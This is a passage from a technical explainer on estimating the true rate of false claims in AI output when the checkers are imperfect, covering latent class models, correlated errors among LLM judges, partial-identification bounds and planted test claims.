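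| Only C | 174 | 3% | 2% |
| Nobody | 514 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The final estimates are a true falsehood rate of 20%, and sensitivities and specificities of 90% and 95% for A, 80% and 90% for B, and 75% and 75% for C. These are the values used to invent the counts. The algorithm estimates that A is the most reliable checker, so it rates a claim that B and C flag but A accepts as more likely to be true than false, although a majority vote would label it false. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", and in this example A's estimated sensitivity is still only 86% after two full rounds.

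The labels alone don't determine which of the two groups contains the falsehoods. If 80% of the claims were false and the checkers usually flagged true claims and passed false ones, the table would be exactly the same. To rule this out, the evaluator has to assume that the checkers are better than chance, meaning Se + Sp > 1. Starting the algorithm from the majority vote normally leads it to the solution that fits this assumption.

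### How many checkers are enough

Three checkers can produce eight combinations of flags, and once the total is fixed, seven of the eight counts are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the true rate. Two checkers give only three free counts for five unknowns.

Hui and Walter showed that two checkers can be enough to estimate error rates if they both label two groups of claims with different true rates of falsehood. The labels in each group give three independent proportions, making six in total. If each checker's error rates are the same in both groups, there are also six unknowns, namely two error rates for each checker and one true rate for each group.

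Their example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the newer Tine test. The first group was 555 people from a study in a school district, and the second was 1,322 people from a study at a sanatorium. The method estimated that infection rates in the two groups were 2.7% and 71.7%, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. In a separate group of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%.

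This is good support for the estimated sensitivities but is not evidence about false positives. Fourteen people in the school district tested positive on both tests. The fitted model expects only about 0.06 people with two false positives, so it counts all 14 as infected. But the model assumes that the tests err independently. Hui and Walter considered that reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, and these were two skin tests. A harmless reaction that made both tests positive would have been counted as an infection.

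An evaluator of AI claims could form the two groups from answers written with and without web access. The estimates become unstable if the groups' true rates of falsehood are close, such as 0.4% and 0.6%. Adding answers from a much less accurate model would separate the rates, but a checker may not be equally accurate on both models' claims.

### When checkers err together

These methods assume that, given whether a claim is true or false, checkers err independently. Among true claims, a flag from one checker should not make a flag from another more likely. The assumption fails if the checkers use the same sources or if some claims are harder than others for everyone.

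Vacek added a term for this dependence in 1985. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, use her formula. In the notation used here, the probability that two checkers both flag a true claim is

f_A × f_B + c,

where c is the covariance of their errors. Suppose each checker wrongly flags 1% of the 9,950 true claims in the running example. Independent checkers would both flag about one of them. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, they would both flag about 21, and if they always made the same mistakes, about 100. With only 50 real falsehoods in the set, even the weaker correlation would matter a great deal.

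The model needs a separate covariance term for false claims, because checkers can also miss the same ones. With two checkers, there are then seven unknowns but still only three independent counts to estimate them from. Standard methods that allow for such dependence require at least four checkers. Dendukuri and Joseph instead add expert judgement as prior distributions.

Dendukuri and Joseph applied this to tests for the parasite Strongyloides in 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada. Stool examinations were positive for 25% of the refugees and blood tests for 77%. Assuming the tests' errors were independent, they estimated an infection rate of 76%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 91%. When they allowed for dependence, the estimate rose to 85%, with an interval from 54% to 99%. With the strongest dependence that the error rates permitted, it was 91% or 95%, depending on the model. They warn that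 the prior would still influence the estimates even with an infinite sample.

*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found that ignoring dependence between two tests generally caused little bias when the shared influence on them was moderate. But a bias of half a percentage point, which is small for a disease that affects a fifth of patients, would double a falsehood rate of 0.5%.

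The data often do not reveal that checkers share errors. With three checkers, the model's seven unknowns can usually fit the seven counts exactly, which leaves no data to test the model against. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which shared errors. The usual checks of fit identified the right pair only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly pointed to the other pair in 50% to 65% of cases. This happens partly because the model counts agreement as evidence of accuracy. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, found that two dependent observers look better than they are, which makes an independent third observer look worse.

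### Shared errors among language models

Using models from different companies does not guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

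Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Wrong reference labels may explain part of this, because when a label is wrong, judges who all answer correctly are all counted as wrong. Errors by these and other leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models, so a mixed panel provided more independent evidence.

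A common way to express the loss is the effective number of checkers,

k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of checkers and r is the average correlation of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an r of 0.39 among nine models judging whether one sentence follows from another, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected with independent errors, and their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. The Dawid–Skene algorithm and similar methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Some of these "errors" probably concern contested items, because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed and treated the majority human answer as correct.

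Running one model repeatedly can add little information. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open language models to decide, ten times per item, whether an answer matched a reference answer. On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten verdicts carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A standard latent-class model was used to estimate the share of wrong answers accepted, but none of its 42 95% intervals contained the value calculated from human labels. Adding a parameter for the correlation between repeated verdicts raised coverage to 90% on the balanced set. Estimating that parameter generally takes at least five verdicts per item, and is impossible if a language model always gives the same verdict on the same item.

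None of these studies had models check factual claims by searching the web. Searching might reduce shared errors that come from training, but it could also lead every checker to the same bad page.

### Three checkers and one outdated page

Suppose that three checkers label the 10,000 claims in the running example. Each catches 90% of the 50 falsehoods and has a false-positive rate of 1%. An outdated page contradicts 60 of the true claims, and all three checkers believe it. Their other errors are independent. The expected counts, rounded, are:

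| Flags | Claims | Really false |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 96 | 36 |
| Two | 12 | 12 |
| One | 120 | 1 |
| None | 9,772 | 0 |

The Dawid–Skene model estimates from these counts that 1.08% of claims are false, more than twice the correct figure. It also overstates the accuracy of all three checkers, estimating a sensitivity of 96% and a false-positive rate of 0.4% for each. Because it assumes that the checkers make errors independently, it gives each of the 96 claims that all three flagged a probability above 99.99% of being false, although 60 of them are true.

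The model's 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.9% to 1.3%. More claims with the same problem would narrow the interval around the wrong value, and a fourth checker who used the same page would increase the model's confidence further. Measures of disagreement don't help either. As *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out, a common one is zero for any unanimous panel, right or wrong. To find the error, the evaluator would have to recheck some of the unanimous flags against other sources.

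### Why rare falsehoods make the estimates unstable

Even when checkers' errors are independent, a latent-class model's information about sensitivity comes only from the false claims. If there are 50 of them and three checkers each catch half, all three will flag about six, and each pair will flag about six that the third misses. The estimated sensitivity depends on these few claims, and the model uses it to estimate how many falsehoods no checker flagged.

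Suppose that the evaluator observes seven claims flagged by each pair and 104 flagged by each checker alone. The estimated true rate depends heavily on the number flagged by all three:

| Claims flagged by all three | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 0.85% |
| 6 | 50% | 0.48% |
| 10 | 63% | 0.41% |

Fewer unanimous flags lead to a higher estimate, because they suggest that the checkers miss more. At a true rate of 0.5%, there is at least a 10% chance of three or fewer unanimous flags, and at least a 10% chance of ten or more. So an evaluator could report twice the rate because one of the checkers happened to miss three claims.

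### Modelling a grader's leniency

The UK AI Security Institute uses regression to compare graders. *Skewed Score* (2025), and a later version presented at ICML in 2026, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, model each score as depending on the grader as well as the answer. For true-or-false labels, a simple version would be:

log-odds of a flag = baseline + effect of the model tested + effect of the grader.

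A negative grader effect means the grader is more lenient than the one used for comparison. Evaluators can add terms to test whether the grader favours long answers or models from its own family, and they can use a hierarchical model to share information across graders and items. They can then estimate what the scores would be without a particular bias.

The demonstrations use simulated data. The method measures a grader's leniency relative to another grader, usually human, so it cannot show that both are too lenient. When falsehoods are rare, a single grader effect describes false positives poorly. In an earlier example, models with true rates of 0.8% and 0.2% had measured rates of 1.71% and 1.18%. Shifting the log-odds of both measured rates by the same amount would leave the odds ratio at about 1.5 instead of restoring the true value of 4. The regression would need a separate grader effect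 for each model, and reliable labels to estimate those effects.

### Bounds instead of a single estimate

An evaluator who can't defend precise labelling error rates can state a range for them and calculate every true rate of falsehood consistent with that range. Economists call this partial identification. Horowitz and Manski applied it to corrupted data in 1995, and Molinari applied it to misclassified data in 2008.

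Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) applied the approach to panels of language models in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. They first proved that without assumptions about the models' accuracy, the true rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, however many models are in the panel, because the models' flags might be unrelated to the truth.

Suppose instead that sensitivity is at least a and specificity at least b. False claims alone contribute at least aπ to the measured rate, so π can't exceed p / a. At the other extreme, the checker might catch every falsehood and wrongly flag a share 1 − b of the true claims, which gives the lower limit. The range is

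(p + b − 1) / b ≤ π ≤ p / a,

with limits below 0% or above 100% cut off. If the evaluator can also justify upper limits for sensitivity and specificity, the range narrows. The lowest true rate comes from putting the highest plausible Se and f into the Rogan–Gladen formula, and the highest from putting in the lowest. For a measured rate of 1.45%:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false-positive rate | True rate |
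|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | At most 2% | 0% to 2.07% |
| At least 70% | At most 1% | 0.45% to 2.07% |
| 80% to 95% | 0.5% to 1.5% | 0% to 1.19% |
| 80% to 95% | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.27% to 0.82% |

The range includes zero whenever the false-positive rate could be as high as the measured rate, because every flag might then be wrong. No value within the range is more likely than another. A larger sample does not narrow the range, and sampling error widens it. If the evaluator uses the ends of the 95% interval for a measured rate based on 10,000 claims, the last range becomes 0.02% to 1.1%.

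Bounds can also account for errors that checkers share. In the example with the outdated page, all three checkers flagged 0.96% of the claims. If each wrongly flags up to 1% of true claims and we don't know how their errors are related, all three could wrongly flag the same 1%. The lower bound on the rate of false claims is therefore zero. Assuming independent errors would reduce the rate at which all three wrongly flag a true claim to one in a million and raise the lower bound to 0.96%, above the real rate of 0.5%.

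The evaluator can put limits on precision instead. If at least 25% of flagged claims are false and at least 99.8% of unflagged claims are true, a measured rate of 1.45% means the true rate is between 0.36% and 1.65%. Manski and Molinari used such limits to estimate the spread of COVID-19. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) argues for limits on sensitivity, because a limit on precision already implies something about the rate being estimated. That objection is weaker when the evaluator has measured precision by rechecking flags.

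The assumed limits are hard to justify. If they come from a comparison with faulty reference labels, they need bounds too. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that when such a comparison gives only a range for a test's accuracy, the true rate calculated from that test is generally a range too.

### Planting claims with known answers

Planted claims provide evidence about a checker's accuracy without relying on other checkers' opinions. In the DeepFact study, Huang and colleagues planted three kinds of error: faulty sourcing, misread evidence and conclusions that go too far. Planting an error takes less work than establishing whether an ordinary claim is true, because a researcher only has to confirm that the change introduced an error.

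Planted errors can be easier to catch than natural ones. A changed number may conflict with the next paragraph, or a quick search may expose it. A model's own mistake is more likely to fit the rest of the answer, and the checker may believe it too. Planted errors can also be harder to catch, if researchers make them subtle while the model's natural errors include claims that no source supports.

If a checker catches 90% of planted errors but only 60% of natural ones, using the 90% figure to correct a measured rate of 1.45% gives 0.51% instead of 0.76%. The choice of true claims used to test the checker can matter more. DeepFact's narrow, cited true claims were probably easier to verify than most. If a checker wrongly flagged 0.5% of such claims but 1% of ordinary true ones, using the 0.5% figure would give a corrected rate of 1.06% instead of 0.51%, with sensitivity held at 90%.

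The proportion of planted errors could also affect how checkers behave. A quarter of the items in DeepFact were planted, most of them false, so about one item in five contained a deliberate error. Checkers who find errors that often might flag claims more readily than they would in ordinary output. But if the evaluator plants a smaller proportion of errors, checkers need to label many more items for the estimate of sensitivity to be as precise.

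Giving every checker the same planted claims can reveal shared errors. In the example with the outdated page, all three checkers would wrongly flag about 18 of 3,000 randomly chosen true claims. Ignoring sampling error, this joint false-positive rate of 0.6% would lower the minimum true rate from 0.96% to about 0.36%. But a sample chosen because its claims are easy to verify might include few or none that all three would wrongly flag, and an evaluator who chose true claims at random would first need a reliable way to establish that they were true.
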